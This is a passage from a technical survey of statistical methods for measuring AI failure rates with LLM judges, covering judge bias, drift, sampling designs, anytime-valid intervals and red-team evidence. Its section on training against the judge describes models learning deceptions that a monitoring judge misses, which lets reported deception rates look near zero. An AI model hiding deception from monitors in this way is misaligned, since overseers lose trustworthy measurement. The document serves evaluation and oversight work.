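Part of this effect may be shared ignorance rather than favouritism. A model that misreads a programming problem will write the wrong code and then judge it correct. Either way, the evaluator gets scores that are too high. In their audit, Landesberg and Narayan also found that calibrated scores were 6.5 points too high when GPT-4o-mini judged its own code.

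Studies also find self-preference on tasks without a checkable answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and every one favoured its own. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) excluded judges' own answers and still found that, in every model family it tested, the judge gave extra support to the family's other models. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for answer quality and found that GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two weaker Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

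Other studies find little or no sign that judges favour their own answers or model family. When GPT-5.6 Luna graded against a detailed rubric in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), it gave its own answers an average of 0.874 and Claude Sonnet 5's answers 0.886. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of judges favouring their own families, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. That model was also the least stable judge and agreed least with humans.

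*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) may explain some of the disagreement. Ten models judged their own and other models' selections of story constraints from a common list, so the text did not reveal any model's writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made the selection. Judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true. Hiding authorship is therefore an easy precaution, but it does not remove a recognisable style.

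Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Self-preference varies so much between judges and tasks that an evaluator can't assume it is negligible or reuse a correction from another study.

### Judges that age

A judge's errors can also change because the models it grades have improved. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term judge drift for when an unchanged judge agrees less with humans as the material it evaluates changes.

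In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges trained on weaker models' solutions to olympiad-style mathematics problems were as accurate on stronger models' solutions. The older, weaker models solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the newer, stronger ones solved 42% to 50%. Each test item paired a correct and an incorrect solution from the same model, and the judge had to pick the correct one. They trained each of three judges on the weaker models' solutions using three methods. All nine resulting judges were less accurate on the stronger models' solutions, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

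Some of that drop may be because strong models' mistakes are harder for anyone to spot. But judges trained on the stronger group's solutions were more accurate on those solutions in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so at least part of the loss came from outdated training data. These newly trained judges lost little accuracy on the older solutions, and some improved. Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on questions they had not seen in training, by up to 10 points.

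The judges in this study were small, built from models of 8 to 24 billion parameters, and a large general-purpose model's accuracy may decline more slowly. The study also measured overall accuracy, not the two error rates that the corrections need. Still, a drop of a few points can change an estimate substantially. If sensitivity stays at 0.80 while specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.92, the running example's Rogan–Gladen estimate rises from 10% to 13.6%.

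### Silent changes to the judge

Scores can also shift when the judge itself is replaced by a newer version. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions. In all five pairs, the average score shifted between versions by more than chance would explain, in one case by 133 points. Statistics that compare only the order of scores would miss most of these differences. The judges' correlations with human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average severity differed by up to 219 points.

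Changing a judge's version can shift its average score or, worse, leave it giving nearly every item the same score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared successive versions of several models on the same machine-learning proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on specially constructed test proposals, but the difference on ordinary ones was small and could have been chance. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, so someone skimming its output might not notice that the scores had become nearly useless for telling proposals apart.

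Zhang and Yang match the remedy to the type of change. If the scores have only moved up or down, recalibration is enough. If the order of the proposals has changed, the evaluator must rescore everything with the new version. If the scores no longer distinguish good from bad, she should not use the new version. They estimate that about 200 test calls are enough to tell which has happened.

The usual way to detect such changes is to keep a fixed set of human-labelled answers, often called anchors, and have the current judge periodically rescore them. Sunkavalli detected four of the five changes with a set of 20 essays, but would have needed about 100 to detect the smallest. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) used 200 anchors to tell whether a fall in a product's scores came from the product or from the judge. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method detected the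 change in all 60 trials on ratings of chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries, and it never wrongly attributed the change to the product.

The anchors and their human labels never change, so any change in the scores on them must come from the judge. But because the anchors include no answers from the new model, they cannot show whether the judge errs differently on it. In the running example, the judge would score the old 500 answers as before and pass the check, while missing 60% of the new model's deceptions. An evaluator therefore needs anchors to detect changes in the judge and fresh human labels to monitor its errors on each new model.

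### Training against the judge

The most worrying cause is developers using the judge's scores to train the model. This rewards any change that lowers the flag rate, including changes that make deception harder for the judge to detect.

Suppose the old model gives deceptive answers 10% of the time, and the judge catches four fifths of them, or 8% of all answers. A developer then trains the model to avoid being flagged. If half of the caught deceptions become honest answers and the other half become deceptions that the judge misses, the true rate falls to 6% and the judge's sensitivity falls to zero. The judge still flags 4.7% of answers, all of them false alarms. The old rectifier turns this into an estimate of 2.2%, and Rogan–Gladen gives slightly less than zero, so both make a real but limited improvement look like near-complete success.

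A developer can cause a milder version of the same problem without training on the judge's scores. Choosing among prompts or model versions by judge score also favours those whose faults the judge overlooks. Landesberg and Narayan describe a team that releases the version its judge prefers, but users hate it because the judge had rewarded long answers.

There is little direct evidence on how much optimising against a judge changes its error rates. Zhang and Yang cite earlier work showing that optimisation can exploit imperfect scoring systems. In their own test of six rounds of revision, they found no moderate or large gain that was specific to one judge. This is only mildly reassuring, because revising a proposal six times applies much less pressure than training a model. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) distinguishes this kind of gaming from a calibration's failure to carry over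 to a new subject, which can happen even when nobody has optimised against the judge.

A second judge that was not used in training gives some protection, but judges share many of their errors, so the model may learn to evade both. Labels collected before training give no protection, because training changed the behaviour they describe. The evaluator needs human labels on a random sample of the final model's answers, including the ones the judge passed.

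### The assumptions side by side

The new model described at the start of this section has a true rate of 0.20. The table shows each estimator's result for that model. Every row except the first and the last uses the 500 labels from the old model.

| Estimator | What must stay the same from the labelled sample to the target | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | Nothing, but misses and false alarms must cancel in the target | 0.120 |
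| Human labels only | The true rate | 0.100 |
| Human labels weighted by prompt | The human label given the prompt's recorded features | 0.100 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | The average of Y − Ŷ | 0.095 |
| PPI++ with a judge weight of 0.60 | The average of Y − 0.60Ŷ | 0.097 |
| Average human label for each judge label | The human label given the judge's label | 0.097 |
| Doubly robust, using prompt and judge label | The human label given those features, with either the weights or the predictions right | 0.097 |
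| Rogan–Gladen | The judge's sensitivity and specificity | 0.093 |
| PPI++ with fresh labels | Nothing across models, but the labels must be a random sample of the new model's answers | 0.200 on average |

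## Choosing which outputs humans label, and when to stop

Each new model needs some human labels of its own. So far the evaluator has chosen which answers to label completely at random and fixed their number in advance. She can often do better by having humans label more of the answers where the judge is unreliable, and by stopping once the estimate is precise enough. With either change, the interval stays valid only if she follows certain rules.

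### Stratified sampling

In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the outputs into groups, called strata, draws a separate random sample from each, and weights each result by that stratum's share of the target. In the running example, the simplest strata are the 2,500 flagged answers and the 17,500 passed ones. If she spreads 500 human labels in proportion to size, about 62 go to flagged answers and 438 to passed ones. The 95% interval is ±0.0195, the same as PPI++ gave with a simple random sample. The two intervals match because stratifying gives the sample the right share of flagged answers from the start, while the judge weight in PPI++ corrects for a wrong share afterwards.

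Proportional sampling spends most of the labels on passed answers, where humans nearly always agree with the judge. Neyman allocation instead gives each stratum labels in proportion to

(its share of the outputs) × (the standard deviation of human labels within it).

64% of flagged answers and 2.3% of passed ones are deceptive, so the standard deviations are 0.48 and 0.15. As a result, 157 labels go to flagged answers and 343 to passed ones. The interval narrows to ±0.017, and the 500 labels give the same precision as about 1,200 would without a judge, up from 910. The advantage over proportional sampling grows as failures become rarer.

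A judge that gives scores allows finer strata. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, split outputs into ten groups by judge score and corrected the judge separately in each. If w_k is the share of outputs in stratum k and λ_k is the judge weight there, the estimate is the sum over all strata of

w_k × [λ_k × (average of Ŷ over N_k) + (average of Y − λ_kŶ over n_k)].

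Separate corrections help most when the judge's errors differ between strata, for example when it overstates deception on one topic and understates it on another. The best allocation follows the same rule as before, but uses the standard deviation of Y − λ_kŶ, the part of the human label that the judge leaves unexplained. This standard deviation is unknown before labelling, so Fisch and colleagues estimate it from the judge's stated confidence. If the judge is overconfident, the allocation is inefficient, but the interval remains valid in large samples. In a test of whether summaries were faithful to their source documents, 300 human ratings combined with the judge gave about the same precision as 600 without it.

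Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured how much stratified sampling and linear correction each contribute, using datasets that already had a human label for every output. On pairs of chatbot answers, proportional sampling from ten score strata reduced the mean squared error by 7% to 38% compared with sampling that ignored the scores. With this sampling in place, even the best possible linear correction removed only another 1.0% to 3.5%, because outputs in the same stratum have similar scores, which leaves little to correct.

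Allocating labels by the judge's confidence was riskier. It reduced the error on 13 of 19 question-answering systems and increased it on six, with changes ranging from a 49.5% fall to a 71.7% rise. In the worst case, the judge's confidence that the cited evidence supported the answers was nearly 100% in the top stratum, so that stratum's allocation fell from 25 labels to five. Humans judged only 77% of those answers to be supported. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with proportional sampling within score strata and a weighted average of the human labels.

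An evaluator could instead label a small pilot sample to learn where the human labels vary, but reusing the pilot labels in the final estimate can bias it. If a stratum's pilot labels happen to include no deceptions, the stratum looks uniform and gets few further labels, so its estimate stays too low. If they include too many deceptions, the stratum gets more labels, which tend to bring its estimate back down. In Liu and colleagues' tests on the question-answering systems, ordinary 95% intervals computed from the pooled pilot and later labels contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

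### Active sampling

Active sampling gives every output its own chance of being labelled. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, proposed concentrating labels where a prediction model is uncertain and relying on its predictions where it is confident. The evaluator sets a probability π for each output, using only what she knows before a human sees it, and a random number generator decides whether to send it for labelling. Let ξ be 1 if a human labels the output and 0 if not. The estimate is the average over the whole pool of

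λŶ + (Y − λŶ) × ξ/π.

Dividing by π is the same inverse-probability weighting that corrects for skipped items, so an answer labelled with probability 0.02 counts 50 times. Since ξ/π averages to 1, each term averages to Y, however bad the judge is. Brawand and colleagues give the variance as

Var(θ̂) = (Var(Y) + E[(Y − λŶ)² × (1/π − 1)])/N.

For a fixed labeling budget, the variance of the estimate is smallest when π, the probability that a human labels an output, is proportional to the judge's typical error on that kind of output, √E[(Y − λŶ)² | X]. Here X is the information known about the output before labeling, Y is the human label, Ŷ is the judge's label, and λ is the weight given to the judge.

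The weights are essential because low-confidence cases are not typical. Suppose again that the judge has low confidence in half of its 2,500 flags, and that only 38% of that half are correct. The evaluator labels 250 of these low-confidence flags and 250 of the remaining answers.

| | Doubtful flags | All other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,250 | 18,750 |
| Deceptive | 475 | 1,525 |
| Flagged by the judge | 1,250 | 1,250 |
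| Human labels | 250 | 250 |
| Labelling probability | 0.20 | 0.0133 |
| Answers each label represents | 5 | 75 |

Without weights, the human labels average 23%, and the plain rectifier is −0.303, which would put the deception rate at −18%. With weights, the errors on doubtful flags add up to 250 × (−0.62) × 5 = −775 answers, and the errors on the others add up to 250 × 0.0147 × 75 = +275. The total is −500 out of 20,000, so the weighted rectifier is −0.025 and the estimate is 10%, which is correct.

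Having humans label every doubtful case and accepting the judge's label on the rest miscounts the deceptive answers. Humans would confirm 475 of the doubtful flags, and adding the judge's 1,250 confident flags gives 1,725 deceptive answers, or 8.6%. This plausible-looking total omits the 400 deceptive answers that the judge passed and includes 125 honest answers that it confidently flagged. Weighting can't correct these errors, because answers outside the doubtful group had no chance of reaching a human.

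Labelling too many doubtful flags also wastes labels. The even split in the table gives an interval of ±0.020. Labelling the two groups in proportion to their size gives ±0.018, and the best split, which labels about 81 doubtful flags, gives ±0.017. The judge is often wrong about doubtful flags, but they are only 6% of all answers.

Very small labeling probabilities create the same problem as large density ratios. At a probability of 0.001, one unexpected label in a pool of 20,000 answers would move the estimate by five percentage points. Setting a minimum probability for every answer limits the effect.

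### Savings from the judge's confidence

Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2025), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, applied active sampling to language models and called the method confidence-driven inference. They asked GPT-4o to label a text and then give the probability that its label was correct. As human labels arrived, they trained a small model to predict GPT-4o's squared error from its stated confidence, and set π proportional to the square root of the predicted error. They also tuned the judge weight.

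The table shows how much more useful 500 human labels were than with no judge. The middle column is for randomly chosen texts with the judge at full weight.

| Quantity estimated | Random labelling | Confidence-driven |
|---|---|---|
| Link between hedging and politeness | −17% | +30% |
| Link between first-person plurals and politeness | −8% | +319% |
| Link between affirming words and a headline's stance on global warming | +14% | +103% |
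| Share of left-leaning articles | +21% | +30% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | +61% | +64% |

For all five quantities, the method needed at least 25% fewer human labels than a human-only study of the same precision. Coverage was between 91% and 97%, against a target of 90%. The largest gains were for relationships between variables. Confidence-driven labelling was only slightly better than random labelling for the two shares, which are the quantities closest to a deception rate. Some of its advantage comes from tuning the judge weight, which the random-labelling method did not do.

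The gains depend on how well the judge's confidence predicts its errors. Tuning the judge weight protects against bad judge labels but not against badly chosen sampling probabilities. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that such probabilities could make the estimate worse than one based on human labels alone. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) addresses this by mixing active with uniform sampling. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), Ma and Candès learn a smooth labelling rule from noisy uncertainty scores.

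Simple stratification is still hard to beat. When Liu and colleagues adapted the robust method to their question-answering data, it was more accurate than its uniform-sampling version for 18 of 19 systems, but more accurate than proportional sampling from score strata for only four.

### Why repeated checking destroys coverage

Labels usually arrive over days or weeks, and evaluators naturally want to keep checking the interval and stop when it looks good. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance, and each further check adds another chance to miss. If the evaluator checks after every 50 labels up to 500, the probability that at least one of the ten intervals misses is about 19%. With 100 evenly spaced checks it is about 37%, and if labeling and checking continue without limit, a miss is eventually certain.

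Suppose a company will release a model only if its deception rate is below 10%, and the true rate is exactly 10%. With a single check, the 95% confidence interval falls entirely below 10% about 2.5% of the time. An evaluator who checks up to ten times as labels come in, and stops at the first such interval, will approve the model about 10% of the time.

An evaluator who stops labeling once the interval is narrow enough tends to stop when the estimate is too low. The width of an interval for a rate depends on the estimate, and a sample with too few deceptions gives both a low estimate and a narrow interval. At a true rate of 10%, there is a 12% chance that the first 20 human labels include no deceptions. The ordinary formula then gives an interval of zero width around zero.

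### Anytime-valid intervals

An anytime-valid method produces a sequence of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The evaluator can then check the interval after every label and stop for any reason.

One way to build such intervals uses betting. For each candidate rate μ, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the true rate is μ. After each human label, the gambler's money is multiplied by

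1 + β(Y − μ),

where β, the size and direction of the bet, must be fixed before the label arrives. If μ is the true rate, the bets are fair, and a gambler making fair bets without borrowing has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The interval therefore consists of every candidate whose gambler has not yet reached $20.

For example, with the candidate μ = 0.30 and a bet of β = −1, each honest answer multiplies the money by 1.3 and each deceptive one by 0.3. If the true rate were 30%, the average multiplier would be 0.7 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 1. But if the true rate is 10%, the money typically grows by about 12% per label and reaches $20 after roughly 26 labels, which rules out 30%.

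*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with active sampling. Its bets use the human labels, weighted by the labelling probabilities, together with the outputs of several AI judges. The method uses earlier labels to estimate the standard deviation of the human label for each kind of item, then sets the next item's labelling probability in proportion to that estimate, with a minimum probability for every item. The guarantee holds at any sample size and however accurate the judges are, but it requires that the items come from a population that isn't changing.

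One test of the method used Chatbot Arena to estimate how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with human voters. The true figure was about 62%. GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash served as cheap judges. The method needed about 870 human labels on average to reach an interval 0.10 wide, 21% fewer than the roughly 1,100 needed by the best competing anytime-valid method. At the same width, it needed 15% fewer labels to estimate the political leaning of news articles and 17% fewer to estimate the prevalence of misinformation in headlines.

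These comparisons are only with other anytime-valid methods. If the evaluator fixes the sample size in advance and computes the interval once, about 360 randomly chosen human labels give the same width without a judge. Anytime validity therefore adds more labels here than the judges and active sampling remove. Planning a few checks in advance is a compromise that requires fewer labels than anytime validity. With five checks at fixed sample sizes and a 99% interval at each, the chance that any interval misses the true value is at most 5%, and an interval 0.10 wide takes about 625 labels without a judge.

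In Gao and colleagues' simulations, their learned rule for choosing which items to label needed 10.4% fewer labels than random sampling. Choosing items where the judges were uncertain did no better than random sampling, and choosing items where they disagreed did much worse. The method can learn to correct judges' predictable errors, so further labels on items with such errors add little. Labels are most useful on items where the human verdict is hard to predict.

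### Rankings and many comparisons

Comparing more models makes a false finding more likely. If ten models were equally good and an evaluator tested all 45 pairs at the 5% level, the probability of declaring at least one false difference would be roughly 60%. Simultaneous intervals correct for this by widening every interval enough that, 95% of the time, all 45 together contain their true differences. For ten equally precise and independent scores, each interval extends about 3.16 standard errors on either side of the estimated difference, instead of 1.96.

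The intervals then give each model a rank-set, the range of ranks it could hold. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better, and the worst is the total number of models minus the number that are clearly worse. These sets can be very wide. On Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, the top model's set ran from 1 to 29.

Platforms also choose which pairs to show voters based on earlier votes, for example by favouring new or highly ranked models. This can change the ranking even with unlimited votes. Suppose model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If every pair gets the same number of votes, all three models get the same Bradley–Terry score. If the platform shows A against B far more often than the other pairs, A gets the highest score and B the lowest.

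*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* corrects for this with the same weights as active sampling. The platform records π, the probability with which it chose each pair. Let g(Y) be the result of a comparison minus the win probability that the scores predict, added to the first model's total and subtracted from the second's. The estimated scores are those that make every model's total zero in

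(average over N judge-only prompts of λg(Ŷ), summed over all pairs) + (average over the human votes of [g(Y) − λg(Ŷ)]/π).

Dividing by π stops frequently shown pairs from counting too much.

The paper tests its method, PP-Rank, on ten models with 10,000 votes and 30,000 judge-only prompts. Each policy chose pairs at random 10% of the time and otherwise by its own rule. The table gives the lowest coverage among the intervals for the 45 score differences. The target coverage was 90%.

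| Pairs the platform favours | Human votes, unweighted | Human votes, weighted | PPI++ | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among the current top five | 40% | 88% | 0% | 88% |
| Closely matched models | 50% | 87% | 0% | 88% |
| Those with the most to learn from another vote (Arena's 2024 rule) | 88% | 88% | 86% | 87% |
| Those with high-scoring models (based on Arena's 2025 rule) | 72% | 88% | 17% | 88% |

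PPI++ did worst under the policies that sampled most unevenly, because it assumes random sampling. Under the policy that favoured the top five, PP-Rank's intervals were 19% narrower than those from weighted human votes alone, and it recovered the exact ranking in 36% of trials instead of 29%. In a separate test, human votes on random pairs identified the best model with certainty in 38% of trials. Choosing pairs for this purpose raised the rate to 52%, and adding PP-Rank raised it to 74%.

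A reward model simulated all the votes in these tests. Real voters are less consistent and may agree less with the judges, so the gains could be smaller on a live platform.

The platform has to keep selecting pairs at random unless the judge predicts every human vote perfectly. The paper proves that if a pair's chance of selection falls to zero, no well-behaved estimator of its win rate can reach the usual precision. A good judge still lets the platform show expensive models less often. In a simulation, this cut costs by 53% when the judge's predictions were the true preference probabilities, but by only 14% when the judge was mediocre.

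Liu and colleagues found that methods that estimated each model's score with less error did not always pick the best model more often. Rankings depend on differences between scores, and some errors cancel in those differences if humans label every model's answers to the same prompts. Choosing answers separately for each model can lose this advantage.

PP-Rank's guarantee applies at one planned time, so it doesn't hold if someone watches a leaderboard and stops when their favourite model ranks first. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) controls errors when a sorting algorithm chooses each comparison based on earlier results. It divides the permitted chance of error among all the comparisons the algorithm might make. For example, sorting ten models by repeated merging takes at most 25 comparisons, so a 5% total allows each a 0.2% chance of being wrong.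 For leaderboards that people check continuously, *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) develops anytime-valid rankings, and *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (2026) does the same for identifying the top few models.

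## Small samples and rare failures

An anytime-valid interval keeps its guarantee with ten labels or ten thousand. Most of the other intervals described so far, including those from plain prediction-powered inference and PPI++, are reliable only when the labelled sample is large enough. An evaluator can't rely on them with 30 labels, or with 5,000 labels if the failure rate is 1 in 10,000.

### How an interval collapses

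Suppose the judge and the humans disagree on 1% of outputs, and the evaluator has 100 human labels. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that her sample contains no disagreements. Every value of Y − Ŷ is then zero, so the rectifier and its estimated standard error are both zero. The formula then accounts only for the sampling error of the judge's average.

Suppose the judge flags 10% of 20,000 outputs, the true rate is 11%, and all the judge's mistakes are misses. A sample with no disagreements gives an interval from 9.6% to 10.4%, which excludes the true rate. Samples with one to five disagreements give intervals that contain it. The nominal 95% interval contains the true rate about 63% of the time.

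Seeing no disagreements in 100 labels is compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 3%, so a realistic interval would run from about 7% to 13%. An evaluator's software may not warn her about this. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduces evalstats, a Python package that chooses statistical methods for small AI evaluations. Arawjo notes that the package treats complete agreement as proof of a perfect judge. As a stopgap, he suggests adding two invented items to the labelled sample, one miss and one false alarm, and disclosing them. In this example, that gives an interval from 7.2% to 12.8%.

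### Intervals for small samples

Human labels collapse in the same way when they include no failures. Several other intervals avoid this.

The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, contains every rate at which the probability of a count at least as extreme as the observed one is 2.5% or more. Its coverage is at least 95% at any sample size. The Wilson interval tests each candidate rate using the standard error at that rate, which doesn't fall to zero when the sample has no failures. The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian, with a prior worth half a failure and half a success.

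The bootstrap redraws samples from the observed labels to measure how much the estimate varies. It can't fix the collapse, because if the observed labels include no failures, the redrawn samples won't either.

Arawjo simulated these intervals for 12 true rates from 2% to 98%, with up to 100 labels and 2,000 repetitions of each case.

| Interval | After 0 failures in 100 labels | Average coverage | Worst coverage | Coverage with 15 labels |
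|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (±1.96 standard errors) | 0% to 0% | 82.6% | 16.6% | 69.1% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 82.5% | 16.6% | 69.4% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.7% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 95.6% |
| Jeffreys | 0% to 2.5% | 95.6% | 89.0% | 96.3% |
| Exact | 0% to 3.6% | 97.6% | 95.0% | 98.6% |

The normal interval's coverage was still only 91% with 100 labels. On samples from real benchmark results, its coverage averaged 91%, compared with 96% for the Wilson interval. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single rate and advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items.

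Bounded intervals, such as Hoeffding's, assume only that each label lies between 0 and 1. They are valid at any sample size but very wide, at ±1.36/√n, or ±13.6 percentage points with 100 labels. For Y − Ŷ, which runs from −1 to 1, the width doubles. Arawjo did not test bounded intervals. The betting intervals from the previous section are also valid at any sample size and are usually much narrower when failures are rare.

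The table covers intervals computed without a judge. Arawjo also applied the prediction-powered correction to the Wilson interval and three others. With simulated and real judge scores, Arawjo found coverage near or above 95%, provided the labelled items were a random sample.

Hofer and colleagues build a Bayesian interval for a yes-or-no judge. They put one Jeffreys prior on the failure rate among flagged outputs and another on the rate among passed outputs. They then draw 10,000 values from the updated distributions and combine each pair using the judge's flag rate. If the judge flagged 10 of the 100 labelled outputs in the collapsed example and humans agreed with every verdict, the interval would be roughly 8% to 12%. With 300 human labels, the method's coverage was 96% to 99% on four datasets. Bayesian methods can still overfit. When they used the same labels to sort outputs into groups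 and to choose the number of groups, coverage dropped to 86% to 92%.

### When the judge makes the estimate worse

PPI++ can do worse than human labels alone when there are few labels, and Mani and colleagues show how to calculate the threshold. For normal data, the cross-fitted version does better only if the correlation is above 1/√(n/2 − 2). By that rule, the judge in the running example would help with as few as ten labels. Their exact formula, which holds for any distribution, gives a threshold of a little over 30.

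Arawjo's alternative to cross-fitting pulls the estimated weight towards a second estimate. The software recomputes the weight on 800 resamples of the labelled data and finds the share of resamples in which it is at least one half. The final weight is

(n × estimated weight + 20 × that share)/(n + 20).

With 20 labels, an estimated weight of 0.6 and a share of 0.7 would give a weight of 0.65. The package also widens the interval to allow for uncertainty in the weight. In Arawjo's tests, cross-fitting kept the false positive rate slightly closer to its 5% target but gave wider intervals. His own method loses a little statistical power when the judge is very good. The package reports no judge-corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels, and he advises at least 30 for each model or condition.

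He also ran nine common significance tests on four sets of real judge scores with no true difference between the groups being compared. Without correction, the tests found a difference 57% to 97% of the time, compared with 4% to 6% for the corrected versions. The setup was deliberately harsh because a different judge scored each group.

In simulations with five-point ratings, false findings were most common when AI judges agreed closely with humans, scoring between 0.80 and 0.90 on standard agreement measures. When a judge has little random error, even a small bias becomes statistically significant.

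A more realistic case used 860 student essays on four topics, each given the average score of six AI judges. The judges' agreement with human raters was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect, a level researchers usually call "substantial". The raw AI scores showed a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the full set of human scores showed none (p = 0.47). Arawjo then made 300 draws of 30 essays per topic for human scoring. The corrected analysis and the human scores alone each produced a false difference in 3.7% of the draws.

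### The rule of three

Safety evaluations often find no failures at all. If the true rate is θ, the chance of seeing none in n independent outputs is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives the 95% upper bound:

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If there are no failures among 500 human labels, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.6%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 labels without a failure. With one failure in n labels, the bound rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

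The rule bounds the rate of whatever the evaluator counts. If a judge flags none of 20,000 outputs, its flag rate is below 0.015%. If the judge catches only half of all failures, the bound on the true failure rate doubles to 0.03%. If the judge's sensitivity is unknown, there is no useful bound on the true failure rate.

### What a judge adds when failures are rare

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and a good judge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Among 20,000 outputs, 20 are failures. The judge flags 18 of them, along with about 200 harmless outputs, so 92% of its flags are false. The squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels, ρ², is only 0.073.

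*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb by which the judge would save about 7% of the human labels. Estimating a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within half its value takes about 15,400 randomly chosen human labels without the judge and 14,200 with it.

Even that small saving requires a large sample. Cross-fitted PPI++ would beat human labels alone from about 32 labels if the threshold for normal data applied, but Mani and colleagues' exact formula puts the break-even point at about 2,400. A sample of that size contains two or three failures on average, about as many as at the running example's break-even point. For rare behaviour, the number of failures in the labelled sample matters more than its total size.

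Labelling flagged outputs at a much higher rate than passed ones looks much better than sampling at random. Neyman allocation assigns 116 of 500 labels to flagged outputs and 384 to passed ones, which makes a flagged output about 27 times as likely as a passed one to get a human label. The variance of the estimate is one sixth of what it would be if the 500 outputs were chosen at random.

But 77% of the remaining variance comes from failures that the judge missed, and 96% of the time the 384 passed outputs contain none of these. The estimate is then about 0.09%. In the other 4% of cases, a single missed failure counts as about 50 outputs and raises the estimate to about 0.35%. The sixfold gain is correct on average over many repetitions, but a typical study produces an estimate that leaves out the missed failures and an ordinary interval that leaves out the uncertainty about them.

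Finding no failures in 384 passed outputs only puts an upper bound of 0.78% on the failure rate among passed outputs. Adding the failures found among flagged outputs raises the bound on the overall rate to roughly 0.9%, which is worse than the 0.6% bound from 500 random labels with no failures. Labelling many flagged outputs is a good way to confirm that failures happen and to collect examples, but bounding the missed failures at 0.1% of all outputs still takes about 3,000 labels on passed outputs.

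She could avoid this if she knew the judge's sensitivity. But to show that it is at least 90%, she needs 29 labelled failures, and the judge must catch all of them. Finding that many by random sampling takes about 29,000 human labels. Writing failures for the test takes less work, but they may be easier to spot than real ones.

### What a clean red-team result can show

In red-teaming, testers try to make a model produce harmful output. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a result with no harmful outputs should change our beliefs. She compares two hypotheses, that the harm rate is p and that it is half of p. A clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

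[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If p is 1%, a run with no failures multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.073, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 7%. If p is 0.1%, the multiplier is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest change that one result can produce within a given budget.

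| Harm rate p | Chance that 520 prompts show no harm | Prompts that reduce this chance to 5% | Clean prompts that cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The largest of the eight test suites reviewed has 2,100 prompts. Suites of this size can provide a lot of information about harms that occur once in a hundred prompts, but very little about those that occur once in ten thousand. Comparing two models is harder, since detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,700 prompts per model.

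The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, should want those odds to fall a hundredfold. That takes 915 prompts without a harmful response if the harm rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. For 520 prompts, this happens when p is above about 0.13%. At a harm rate of 1%, we would expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so seeing only one also favours the lower rate, though less strongly than seeing none. A single failure does show that the model is capable of the behaviour, which no clean run can rule out.

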